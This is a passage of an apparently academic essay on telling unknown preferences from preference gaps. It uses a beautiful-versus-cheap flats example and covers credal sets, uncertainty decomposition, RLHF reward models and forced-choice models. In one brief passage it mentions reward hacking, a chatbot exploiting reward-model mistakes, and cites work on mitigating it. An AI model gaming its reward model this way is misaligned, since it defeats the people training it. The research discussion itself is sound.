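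If this principal had to choose, they could take A over (0, 12) on Monday and B over A on Tuesday. No single weight fits both choices, since the first requires a weight of at least 0.545 and the second a weight of at most 0.5. Levi sees nothing irrational in this, because a person who faces two separate decisions needn't use the same member of the set for both. But a careless principal with an exact weight might make the same two choices.

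Seidenfeld describes a similar test for probabilities. If someone with an exact but unreported probability finds two options equally acceptable, their probability must be the one at which the options tie, and this determines what they should choose from a second pair. Someone with an indeterminate probability covering the same interval can find both options acceptable in both pairs. In the flats example, if a principal with an exact weight would be equally happy to take A or B, that weight must be 0.5, so they should prefer A once it improves by a point. A principal for whom the whole interval is permissible need not prefer A after that improvement.

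These predictions assume that the principal knows their own state, but Levi accepts that people may not know what is in their own black box. A principal who has a weight of 0.53 but can't find it by introspection may answer just like a principal with a gap.

### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from tastes

A and B are unranked because of the principal's tastes, since the principal knows everything relevant about both flats. Options can also be unranked because of the principal's beliefs. Suppose the city may build a noisy tram line past the cheap flat. The principal values that flat at 80 points without the tram and 40 with it, and values the beautiful flat at 60. If the tram has probability p, the cheap flat's expected value is 80 − 40p. With p anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, this ranges from 52 to 72, so the flats are unranked even though the utilities are exact.

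An announcement from the city would close this gap, whereas no fact about trams would help a principal who can't weigh beauty against money. But we can't assume that a credal set represents ignorance about the principal and a utility set represents a missing preference. The principal may have an exact probability for the tram that they haven't told the assistant, or only an indeterminate one. Similarly, a range of weights may describe a principal who has an exact weight or one who doesn't.

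When both sets have several members, the two readings can even lead to different rankings. Levi shows this in a dispute with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and his numbers also work for flats. The principal can take a decent flat now or join a waiting list that ends in either an excellent flat, worth 1, or a dreadful one, worth 0. The assistant has two hypotheses:

- The principal gives the excellent flat a 40% chance and values the decent one at 0.5.
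- The principal gives the excellent flat a 20% chance and values the decent one at 0.3.

The waiting list has an expected value of 0.4 on one hypothesis and 0.2 on the other, so the decent flat is better on both. If one of these hypotheses is true, the assistant has a definite ranking. But suppose that both probabilities and both utilities are permissible for the principal. Levi holds that every combination of them is then permissible too, including a 40% chance of the excellent flat with a value of 0.3 for the decent one. The waiting list is better on that combination, so there is a gap.

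An assistant can't reliably tell the readings apart by whether a set stores its probabilities and utilities in fixed pairs, because the convention isn't universal. Cailloux and Destercke mention work by Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni, who use a set of such pairs to represent preferences that really are incomplete.

Levi's other rule about the shape of sets doesn't settle the question either. He requires sets of permissible functions to be convex, so in the flats example, if weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are permissible, every weight between them is too. A set of hypotheses, by contrast, can have gaps, since an assistant might know that its principal is one of two people, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. But an interval without gaps fits both readings, and Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, acknowledges that Seidenfeld and two colleagues have objected to convexity.

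### Incomparability as several permissible orderings

Levi's permissible functions have a close counterpart in the philosophy of value. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from the idea that one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it. There are often several acceptable ways to weigh the relevant considerations, and each produces a permissible preference ordering. If all the permissible orderings put one option higher, it is better. If they disagree, the options are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. (The authors reserve "incomparable" for the more extreme case in which no permissible ordering ranks the two at all.)

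The flats fit this account well, since each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a complete ordering and the orderings disagree about A and B. The account also explains how a one-point improvement to A can fail to make it better than B. The improvement raises A's score under every weight, but A still doesn't outscore B under all of them.

However, a person can prefer one of two options even if the two are incommensurable, just as they can if the two are on a par. A principal could settle on a weight of 0.53 and rank every flat by it, while agreeing that 0.45 would have been just as reasonable. Hájek and Rabinowicz also suggest a more personal interpretation of their model, in which the orderings are like jurors in one person's head who don't quite agree. Disagreement among the orderings amounts to a preference gap only on this interpretation.

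Hájek and Rabinowicz's main innovation is to let incommensurability come in degrees, which they measure by the share of permissible orderings that agree. Einstein and Bach are hard to compare for genius, Einstein and Schumann are easier, and Einstein clearly beats the mediocre composer Salieri. In the flats example, after a one-point improvement, A beats B for every weight above 0.45. If all the weights count equally, A wins on three quarters of them, so it is fairly close to being better than B.

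Someone who believes in a single unknown weight would do the same calculation. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the principal prefers the improved flat. So attaching numbers to the members of a set doesn't reveal which reading is right. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that their measure obeys the rules of probability, but interpret it as the importance of each group of orderings. Lyon gives a similar warning about a model in which probability functions belong to a set to different degrees. These degrees don't measure anyone's uncertainty about which function is correct, even though they look like probabilities.

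A third possible interpretation is vagueness. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that people who explain hard comparisons by vagueness could adopt the whole model, treating each ordering as one way to make "better" precise. They prefer their own interpretation because of their view about what "better" means, and nothing in the model supports that preference.

The authors developed their account to answer a puzzle in population ethics about whether a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) argues that the account avoids this conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks. That objection doesn't count against using several orderings to represent an unresolved choice between flats.

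### A set for the principal and uncertainty about the set

A single set can't distinguish the assistant's ignorance from the principal's lack of a preference, because the same range can represent either. The remedy is to represent them at two levels. The inner set contains all the weights that are permissible for the principal, and has only one member if the principal has an exact weight. The outer level represents the assistant's uncertainty about which inner set is the principal's.

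The table shows five inner sets that an assistant might consider possible, and what each implies about the flats.

| Permissible weights for the principal | A or B? | A improved by 1 point, or B? | A improved by 3 points, or B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 0.42 | prefers B | prefers B | prefers A |
| only 0.5 | indifferent | prefers A | prefers A |
| only 0.53 | prefers A | prefers A | prefers A |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | gap | prefers A | prefers A |
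| 0.4 to 0.6 | gap | gap | prefers A |

If the assistant pools the weights, it gets the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and loses the differences between the rows. With two levels, it can represent a principal who probably has an exact weight near 0.5 but might have a wide gap. It can also be sure of a gap without knowing its width. A principal with the narrow gap in the fourth row behaves like an indifferent one when A improves by a full point. An improvement of 0.2 points would distinguish them, because it would break an exact tie but not close the narrow gap.

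Several authors already allow for something like this. Levi's black box can contain a set of permissible functions, so a person may be unsure which indeterminate state they are in. Lyon notes that people may have imperfect access to their own indeterminate beliefs. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start from a collection of possible models of a person's preferences, some of which may allow incomparability. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that the class of permissible orderings could have vague boundaries, so it may be indeterminate whether two options are incommensurable.

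The two-level representation can be used whether or not preference gaps exist. An epistemicist about preferences can give every inner set exactly one member, which puts all the uncertainty at the outer level. Someone who believes in gaps can allow larger inner sets. The assistant can leave the question open by giving some probability to each possibility, though it's unclear whether it could learn the right probabilities from data.

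A principal who has no exact weight probably doesn't have a set of weights that stops at exactly 0.6 either, so one could object that two levels are as arbitrary as one. Lyon makes this point about beliefs and concludes that sets with sharp edges are useful but imperfect models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the resulting regress, from sets of probabilities to sets of sets and beyond, and recommends adding only as much complexity as the purpose requires. Two levels have a clear purpose for an assistant, since the inner one represents the principal's preferences and the outer one represents the assistant's knowledge of them. The assistant has to keep the levels separate when it uses them, because averaging everything into a single weight would rank every pair of flats, even where the principal's preferences have gaps.

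## Does the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty capture the difference?

Machine-learning researchers distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, a division that looks much like the one between an unknown preference and a missing one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the outcome itself, so more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would settle only the second.

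The split only partly captures the difference between an unknown preference, which would count as epistemic uncertainty, and a preference gap, which would count as aleatoric. It applies to predictions, and an assistant usually predicts choices. The split can therefore separate what the assistant would learn from seeing more choices from what it wouldn't. But unpredictable choices don't establish that a principal has a gap, since principals can be unpredictable without one, and even perfectly predictable choices don't rule a gap out.

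### Dividing one bit of uncertainty

Suppose an assistant has to predict whether its principal will pick the beautiful flat or the cheap one, and the principal faces this choice many times. Call the probability that they pick the beautiful flat their choice rate. If the rate is p, the uncertainty about a single choice is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit at a rate of 50%, about 0.29 bits at 5% or 95%, and 0 when the choice is certain.

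An assistant that doesn't know the rate can give a probability to each rate it considers possible. The usual decomposition, which Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) use in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, is then

total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average rate. The expected entropy, which is the average of H(p) over the possible rates, counts as aleatoric. The remainder is the mutual information, which counts as epistemic.

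Suppose an assistant considers rates of 5% and 95% equally likely. The average is 50%, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. A single choice has an entropy of 0.29 bits at either rate, so 0.29 bits of the total are aleatoric and 0.71 are epistemic. An assistant that is certain the rate is 50% also has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

Both assistants make the same forecast today, but they differ in how much they can learn. If the principal now picks the beautiful flat, the first assistant's probability for the 95% rate rises from 50% to 95%, and its uncertainty about which rate is right falls from 1 bit to 0.29. This drop of 0.71 bits equals the mutual information. The second assistant will still forecast 50% after a hundred more choices.

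This affects which questions an assistant should ask. In uncertainty sampling, a common method, a system asks people about the cases where its forecast is closest to 50-50, so it would treat these two assistants' situations alike. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, propose asking only where epistemic uncertainty is high, and their experiments gave promising results. An assistant that did this would stop repeating a question once it could learn nothing more from the answers.

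### An assistant that knows nothing

Under the entropy decomposition, most of an assistant's uncertainty counts as aleatoric, or irreducible, even when the assistant has no information. If it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its total uncertainty is again 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits are aleatoric. This is because many of the rates it considers possible would make the principal hard to predict.

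Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by measuring which predictions the data still support. Each possible rate gets a plausibility between 0 and 1, according to how well it explains the data compared with the best-fitting rate. Each rate also favours one flat by some margin. A rate of 95%, for example, favours the beautiful flat by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. To find the support for a flat, take the smaller of plausibility and margin for each rate, and then the highest result over all rates. The two kinds of uncertainty are

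epistemic = the smaller of the two flats' supports,

aleatoric = 1 − the larger of the two flats' supports.

Epistemic uncertainty is therefore high when both answers are plausible, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when the data support neither. The table shows the results of both methods for three assistants, all of which forecast 50%.

| What the assistant thinks about the rate | Aleatoric, in bits | Epistemic, in bits | Aleatoric, set-based | Epistemic, set-based |
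|---|---|---|---|---|
| either 5% or 95% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| certainly 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| anything from 0% to 100% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |

If the principal keeps picking each flat equally often, an assistant that starts with no information moves gradually from the third row towards the second on the set-based measure. After five picks of each flat, the epistemic part is about 0.41 and the aleatoric part about 0.59. After fifty of each, they are about 0.18 and 0.82. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also gives measures of both parts for "Levi agents", which hold a credal set instead of a single distribution.

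The simplest kind of unknown preference can count as high or low epistemic uncertainty, depending on the measure. Suppose the principal always picks the flat they prefer, and the assistant knows this but doesn't know which flat it is. The rate at which they pick a given flat must then be either 0% or 100%. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is maximal epistemic uncertainty if we measure how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to minimal if we measure how many remain. Other researchers measure how far a case lies from the training data, which gives no fixed answer here. Disagreement is the more useful measure for deciding whether to ask the principal another question, since a single answer would reveal which flat they prefer.

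### Different principals behind the same rate

Each of these principals picks the beautiful flat half the time:

- One has a preference gap and picks arbitrarily.
- One is indifferent and flips a coin.
- One prefers the cheap flat but clicks without reading.
- One wants the beautiful flat after a good day at work and the cheap one after a bad day.

An assistant that knows only the choice rate will assign 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty to all four principals, though only the first has the kind of missing preference it is looking for. The assistant might be able to tell them apart by their choices between other pairs of flats.

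A gap can also leave the aleatoric part at zero. Suppose a principal can't rank the flats and always takes whichever one the assistant lists first. If the assistant always lists the beautiful flat first, the principal takes it every time, and the assistant soon predicts every choice correctly. On either measure, the assistant has almost no uncertainty left, but a principal who strongly prefers the beautiful flat would produce the same data.

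So a preference gap is not a kind of uncertainty. An assistant could be certain that its principal has a gap, and so have nothing left to learn about how they rank the flats, and still have no idea which one they will pick.

Wang makes a related objection to using policy entropy to identify hard choices. Policy entropy measures how evenly a system spreads its probability over the actions it could take. A travel agent program that gives Lisbon and Barcelona 50% each has high policy entropy, but this could be because the program is uncertain, because the cities are equally good, or because they are incomparable. The same objection applies to an assistant's forecast of its principal's choice. Splitting the entropy partly answers the objection by letting the assistant set aside the uncertainty that more data would remove, but equality and incomparability both stay in the aleatoric part.

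*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers want to define many different quantities, while the split has room for only two. This is a problem for preferences, where it would help the assistant to distinguish gaps, ties, mistakes and moods. Estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty more accurately will not separate all four.

### When the principal doesn't know either

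Suppose the principal prefers the beautiful flat but would find this out only after a trial week in each, and for now picks at random. Epistemic uncertainty is about what the assistant doesn't know, and watching more random picks won't teach it anything. The split therefore counts the principal's ignorance as aleatoric, even though a trial week in each flat would remove it.

If the assistant could arrange the trial week, the same uncertainty would count as epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that what counts as "reducible" depends on what we hold fixed. In one of their examples, two groups overlap when a learner sees only one feature of each case, but separate completely once it sees a second. Similarly, for the principal whose choices depend on their day at work, an assistant that also recorded how the day went could predict every choice, and 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty would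 disappear. But being able to predict the choices wouldn't show that the principal had a stable ranking of the flats.

Researchers disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that counts whatever the best model of a chosen type can't predict, and another that counts only what no model could predict from the available inputs. They argue that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is especially unclear in conversation, because a chatbot can ask for information it lacks. For example, a principal asked "which flat is better?" may give different answers depending on whether they're thinking of living there or subletting it, but a follow-up question would clear this up.

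If the principal has a gap in their preferences, a follow-up question may prompt them to form a preference rather than reveal an existing one. That also lowers the assistant's uncertainty.

Even if epistemicists are right and two options that seem incomparable have a ranking that nobody could discover, the assistant would record the same aleatoric uncertainty as it would if they had no ranking.

### Disagreement between people

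AI companies usually learn preferences from many people at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask annotators to compare pairs of chatbot answers, and use the results to train a reward model, which predicts human preferences by giving each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next.

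The standard reward model nevertheless uses one set of scores for everybody. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to 1952, the probability that someone prefers A to B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is the score. If people choose A half the time, the two scores must be equal.

Suppose 100 people in each of two cities compare the two flats once. In the first city, 50 firmly prefer the beautiful flat and 50 firmly prefer the cheap one. In the second, all 100 have a preference gap and pick arbitrarily. Both cities produce roughly even results, so in each case the reward model gives the flats equal scores and assigns the choice 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. But in the first city nobody has a preference gap, and an assistant that knew its own principal's preference could predict their choice.

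Options can also be incomparable when there is no disagreement or uncertainty. Wang imagines ethicists who are all certain that no single way of weighting two values is correct, and some options are still incomparable.

Researchers often use "aleatoric" for disagreement between people. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) applies the label to the variance of several annotators' ratings and gives less weight to rewards where that variance is high. The experiments used three synthetic annotators. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) asked language models to represent a diverse population and rate a text's aesthetic value as an interval between 1 and 100, with a wider interval if people would disagree strongly. An interval from a to b has a variance of (b − a)²/12, so one from 40 to 70 has a variance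 of 75. One person who couldn't settle on a rating might give the same interval, and so the same variance.

These methods suit a company that wants to avoid training on contested judgements, but an assistant can learn little from them about its own principal. To distinguish the two cities, the assistant would have to ask the same people twice. People with firm preferences would repeat their answers, while those who picked arbitrarily would switch about half the time.

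In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric estimate tracks human disagreement only when the data record how annotators disagreed, while the epistemic estimate tracks the model's errors with or without those records. A system would presumably also need labels that mark options as incomparable, and annotators who always pick a winner don't provide them.

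### What current reward models estimate

A basic reward model gives each answer a single score, with no indication of how reliable it is. Training the model several times is one way to find out. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. Since the answer didn't change, the variation reflects limited data and randomness in training, which are both sources of epistemic uncertainty.

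*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching a margin of error to each score. Two train several versions of part of the model, one switches off random parts of a trained model, and one calculates a distribution over the weights of the model's final layer. Suppose such a model scores the beautiful flat at 1.0 and the cheap one at 0.6, each give or take 0.5. It estimates that people prefer the beautiful flat 60% of the time, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. With enough data the range might shrink to 60%, and the remaining unpredictability in people's choices would be aleatoric.

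The researchers tuned the four methods on about 62,000 comparisons and tested them on a standard benchmark, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best, and the choice of method mattered less than whether the underlying model had already been trained to score answers. In the two models they examined most closely, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the upper and lower bounds missed by less than 0.01.

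Those figures are good, but they don't validate the split. The error for the bounds counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside them, so a useless range from 0% to 100% would have zero error. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks methods by how often they are confident and right, minus a penalty for being confident and wrong. Neither test checks what causes the remaining uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* also assumes that each answer has one exact score. In its model, aleatoric uncertainty comes only from randomness in how people choose between scored answers, and uncertainty about the scores is entirely epistemic. A principal with a gap in their preferences doesn't fit this model. If they pick each flat half the time, the model will treat them as indifferent.

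Other reward models add randomness to the scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a random variable for each answer represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and a distribution over the model's final weights represents what the model hasn't learned. *RewardUQ* explains that adding random noise to the scores pulls the predicted choice rate towards 50%. Such noise can represent a principal whose judgement fluctuates, but who has an exact score for each flat at any moment.

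Researchers also discard information when they record comparisons. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that a preference with 51% confidence and one with 99% confidence both get the same label, "A won". They recommend lowering an answer's score where the reward model is uncertain, so that a chatbot can't exploit the reward model's mistakes, but this works only if the measured variance is epistemic. The variance is also hard to measure, since an estimate from an ensemble of five models has a typical error of about 71%.

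A system that mistook a gap in the principal's preferences for epistemic uncertainty would penalise both flats as poorly understood, even if it understood the principal perfectly. That could lead it to favour a third flat that the principal likes less than either.

### Can training produce reliable epistemic estimates?

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often measure nearly the same thing. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Bálint Mucsányi and others in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as the aleatoric ones. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a much cleaner separation, so the overlap isn't inevitable, but a system with outputs labelled "aleatoric" and "epistemic" may not have separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

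A suitable loss function (a rule that scores predictions against outcomes) can train a system to report ordinary probabilities faithfully, but apparently not its epistemic uncertainty. With ordinary probabilities, a system that expects the principal to pick the beautiful flat 70% of the time gets the best expected score by reporting 70%. To report its epistemic uncertainty, the system would have to give a whole distribution over possible choice rates. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the loss functions proposed for this purpose don't reward faithful reports. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extended the result and concluded that there seems to be no loss function that rewards them.

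The two assistants from the start of the section show why. One considers rates of 5% and 95% equally likely, and the other is certain that the rate is 50%. The loss depends only on what the assistant reports and which flat the principal picks. Both assistants give each flat a 50% chance of being picked, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. Therefore, no loss function can make one report uniquely best for the first assistant and a different report uniquely best for the second.

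Some methods widen the reported distribution by penalizing narrow ones, but the width then depends partly on how large a penalty the designer chose. It is also unclear what the right width would be. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) uses, as a practical reference, how much an ordinary model's predictions would vary if we retrained it on fresh samples of data. The paper doesn't present this as the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty.

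The impossibility result applies only to systems that learn to report their uncertainty by minimising a loss on single outcomes. Retraining a model ten times and comparing the results avoids this limit, although the resulting estimate depends on how the models differ. Using several labels for the same input also avoids it, with a formal guarantee.

Ahdritz and colleagues describe a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone on an X-ray needs a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half one that doesn't, but the model can't distinguish them. The opinions split evenly in both cases if only one doctor judges each scan. But when two doctors judge each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

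The same method would work for an assistant that sees many pairs of flats it can't tell apart. If the principal has a 50% chance of choosing the first flat in every pair, two independent choices from the same pair will agree half the time. If that chance is 5% for half the pairs and 95% for the rest, they will agree 90.5% of the time. A second choice from each pair therefore lets the assistant distinguish the two cases, which it couldn't do with only one.

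Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor higher-order calibrated if the mixture of rates it predicts matches the real mixture among the cases it treats alike. They prove that such a predictor's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over those cases, without assuming anything about how the data arose. Two labels per case are enough for some measures of uncertainty, and more labels bring the predictor closer to full calibration. The guarantee doesn't cover individual cases, so an assistant couldn't use it to tell whether this pair of flats is one of the unpredictable ones.

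It also requires the repeated labels to be independent, which is hard to achieve with one principal. Someone who picked the cheap flat arbitrarily on Monday may remember this on Tuesday and pick it again to be consistent, which makes incomparability look like a firm preference. Asking a second person avoids the memory problem but measures disagreement between people instead. The assistant could wait a few months before asking its principal again, but by then they may have changed their mind.

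## Can forced choices reveal which of the two lies behind them?

Most data about preferences come from forced choices, in which people must pick one of two options and cannot decline or report a tie. AI companies usually question annotators this way, and an assistant that only sees what its principal books or buys has much the same kind of data. A principal who picks each of two flats half the time might have a complete ranking but make mistakes, or might have a preference gap. Under some natural assumptions, both kinds of principal would also respond identically to a small improvement in one of the flats.

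### One utility plus noise

In the standard model, each option has a single utility for the person, and a random error changes how good it seems at the moment of choice. The person picks whichever option seems better. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability of picking A over B is

Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is the probit model. The Bradley-Terry formula for reward models has the same structure, with a slightly different curve.

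In the model, the larger the difference in utility between two options, the more reliably the person picks the better one, and nothing else about the pair affects the choice. The model can't represent a preference gap, because a gap isn't a utility difference of any size, including zero.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe a broader model in which a person has several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible and protecting their family. For each choice, the model separately totals the support for each option. If both totals are tiny, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are large and similar, the person is in conflict, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

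The standard model keeps only the difference between the totals, which is close to zero in both cases. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry, probit and similar models are the special case of their model in which conflict and indifference are impossible and each choice can be judged separately from the others.

### Two utilities that look like noise

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, considers a principal with two utilities, such as the beauty and cheapness of a flat. Under the unanimity rule, two flats are incomparable when the utilities disagree about which is better. A principal who has to choose anyway weighs one utility against the other, using a slightly different weight each time. The paper proves that this principal's choices look like those of someone with a single utility who makes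 mistakes, and makes more of them when the two utilities conflict.

Let d₁ be A's value minus B's on the first utility, and d₂ the same difference on the second.

1. If the first utility has weight w, A's overall lead is w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂. The person picks A when this is positive.
2. The weight varies around an average of t. It follows a beta distribution, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and a larger strength parameter s makes it vary less. For large s this is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation τ = √(t(1 − t)/s), so w is roughly t + τz, where z is a standard normal variable.
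3. Substituting this for w, A's overall lead is t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂ + τz(d₁ − d₂).
4. The first two terms are fixed, and give A's lead at the average weight. The last term is random, with a standard deviation of τ|d₁ − d₂|.
5. The probability of picking A is therefore about Φ((t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|)).

This is the probit formula again, except that the noise depends on the pair. The noise is large when A is far ahead on one utility and far behind on the other, and disappears when A's lead is the same on both.

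For example, if t = 0.5 and s = 25, then τ = 0.1. The beautiful flat leads by 1 on beauty and trails by 1 on cheapness. Its average lead is 0 and the noise is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the principal picks it 50% of the time. If the flat improves by 0.1 on both utilities, its leads become 1.1 and −0.9. Its average lead is then 0.1 and the noise is still 0.2, so the principal picks it with probability Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

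The principal might also pick each of two identical flats half the time. But if one improves by 0.1 on both utilities, it scores higher at every weight, so the principal picks it 100% of the time.

This is the small-improvement test expressed in choice rates. The improvement breaks an exact tie completely, but it raises the choice rate for a conflicting pair only from 50% to 69%. An assistant could easily take the 69% as evidence of a gap.

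### The same rates from a single utility

A principal with one utility and no gap can also produce the 69%. Suppose the two flats have equal utility, and the noise in comparing them has a standard deviation of 0.2. The principal picks each flat half the time. If one flat's utility then rises by 0.1, they pick it with probability Φ(0.1/0.2), which is again 69%. This principal prefers the improved flat but sometimes fails to notice that it's better, whereas the principal with two utilities doesn't prefer it, because it is still more expensive.

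The identical flats would tell these principals apart if the noise were the same for every pair. With noise of 0.2, the principal with one utility would pick the improved one of two identical flats only 69% of the time, not 100%. But noise may well vary between pairs. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses models in which every option has a true utility, but people choose more randomly when they have to trade off very different attributes. For each of the three possibilities, the table shows how often the principal picks the beautiful flat, or the improved one of two identical flats.

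| Principal | Conflicting pair | Improved by 0.1 | Improved by 0.2 | Improved by 0.4 | Identical pair, one improved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two utilities, varying weight | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| One utility, constant noise | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% | 69% |
| One utility, more noise for harder comparisons | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% | 100% |

The first and third rows match because they come from the same formula, so more pairs wouldn't separate them. A high choice rate doesn't rule out a gap. After an improvement of 0.4, the first principal picks the beautiful flat 98% of the time, although that flat still trails by 0.6 on cheapness.

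Economists can test whether the difficulty of comparisons behaves like a distance, but this wouldn't help the assistant. In moderate utility models, comparing A with C is never harder than comparing A with B and B with C combined. Weak utility models drop this condition. The choices of a principal with two utilities satisfy the condition, because the noise depends only on how far apart the flats are on a single scale, beauty minus cheapness. The test result would therefore also be consistent with a principal who has one true utility for each flat and some trouble comparing them.

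Without an assumption about noise, choice rates don't even show which of two options has the higher utility. Suppose B is better by 0.1, but the error in comparing them favours A by 0.4 in 60% of cases and B by 0.6 in the other 40%. The errors average zero, yet the person picks A 60% of the time. *Time Will Tell* (2018) gives a condition on response times under which choices reveal the better option whatever the noise looks like. But the result assumes that each option has a utility, so it doesn't tell us whether someone finds the options incomparable. People might answer slowly because two options are nearly equal or because they feel conflicted about them.

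### Why more observation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases or mistakes. They prove that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

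A principal who always takes the cheap flat may prefer it and choose well, prefer the beautiful flat and always choose badly, or value both equally and take the cheap one out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann give every outcome a number, so their framework can represent indifference but not incomparability. But the same argument applies to incomparability, since a principal who can't rank the flats could have the same habit.

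Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. One very simple explanation is that people want to do exactly what they do, which would mean that nobody ever makes a mistake. We can also take any reasonable explanation and reverse both its reward function and its planner. The result is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour, but implies the opposite preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which we can't get from observation alone.

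The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. If a theory said that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts, no experiment could change its probability relative to general relativity. This makes no practical difference, because either theory will do for making predictions. Two theories of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI system could act very differently depending on which one it used. If an assistant initially thinks that a single utility with variable noise is four times as likely as a gap, and both predict the same forced choices, it will still think so after seeing 10,000 of them.

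The theorem allows for very strange planners, but people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Most would dismiss the idea that a principal always picks the flat they like less. But common sense doesn't rule out the third row of the table, since it is quite plausible that people have trouble comparing very different flats. An assistant with sensible assumptions about human error could therefore learn many ordinary preferences and still be unable to identify a gap.

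### Is incomparability invisible in behaviour?

Wang argues that incomparability can't be "captured purely behaviouristically". We define it through conceptual and normative reflection, and choices alone don't clearly distinguish it from equality or uncertainty. Wang criticises studies of how language models choose, which assume that for any two options a model either prefers one or is indifferent.

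The example of the flats supports Wang's argument for forced choices between two options. But if the argument were extended to all behaviour, it would apply to ordinary preferences too. We infer that someone who buys tea every day likes it only because we assume that people don't systematically buy what they dislike. If such assumptions are acceptable for inferring that someone likes tea, similar ones should be acceptable for inferring gaps. Wang also accepts that, in principle, enough good behavioural data and human labels could train an AI system to reproduce people's responses to hard choices.

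Other kinds of behaviour can add evidence, but we have to make assumptions to interpret them. Repeating a question can distinguish a firm preference from an unstable choice, if the answers are independent and the preference doesn't change between them. Improving one option in small steps can distinguish incomparability from an exact tie, if we know how noise varies between pairs.

### Larger menus and linked choices

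A forced choice among three options can provide information that choices between pairs don't. The earlier example had three flats, a beautiful one (10, 0), a cheap one (0, 10) and a compromise (4.5, 4.5). The principal's weight on beauty again averages 0.5 and varies by about 0.1. They pick the beautiful flat over the cheap one half the time, and pick each of these over the compromise 69% of the time. Someone with one utility and independent errors could have the same three rates.

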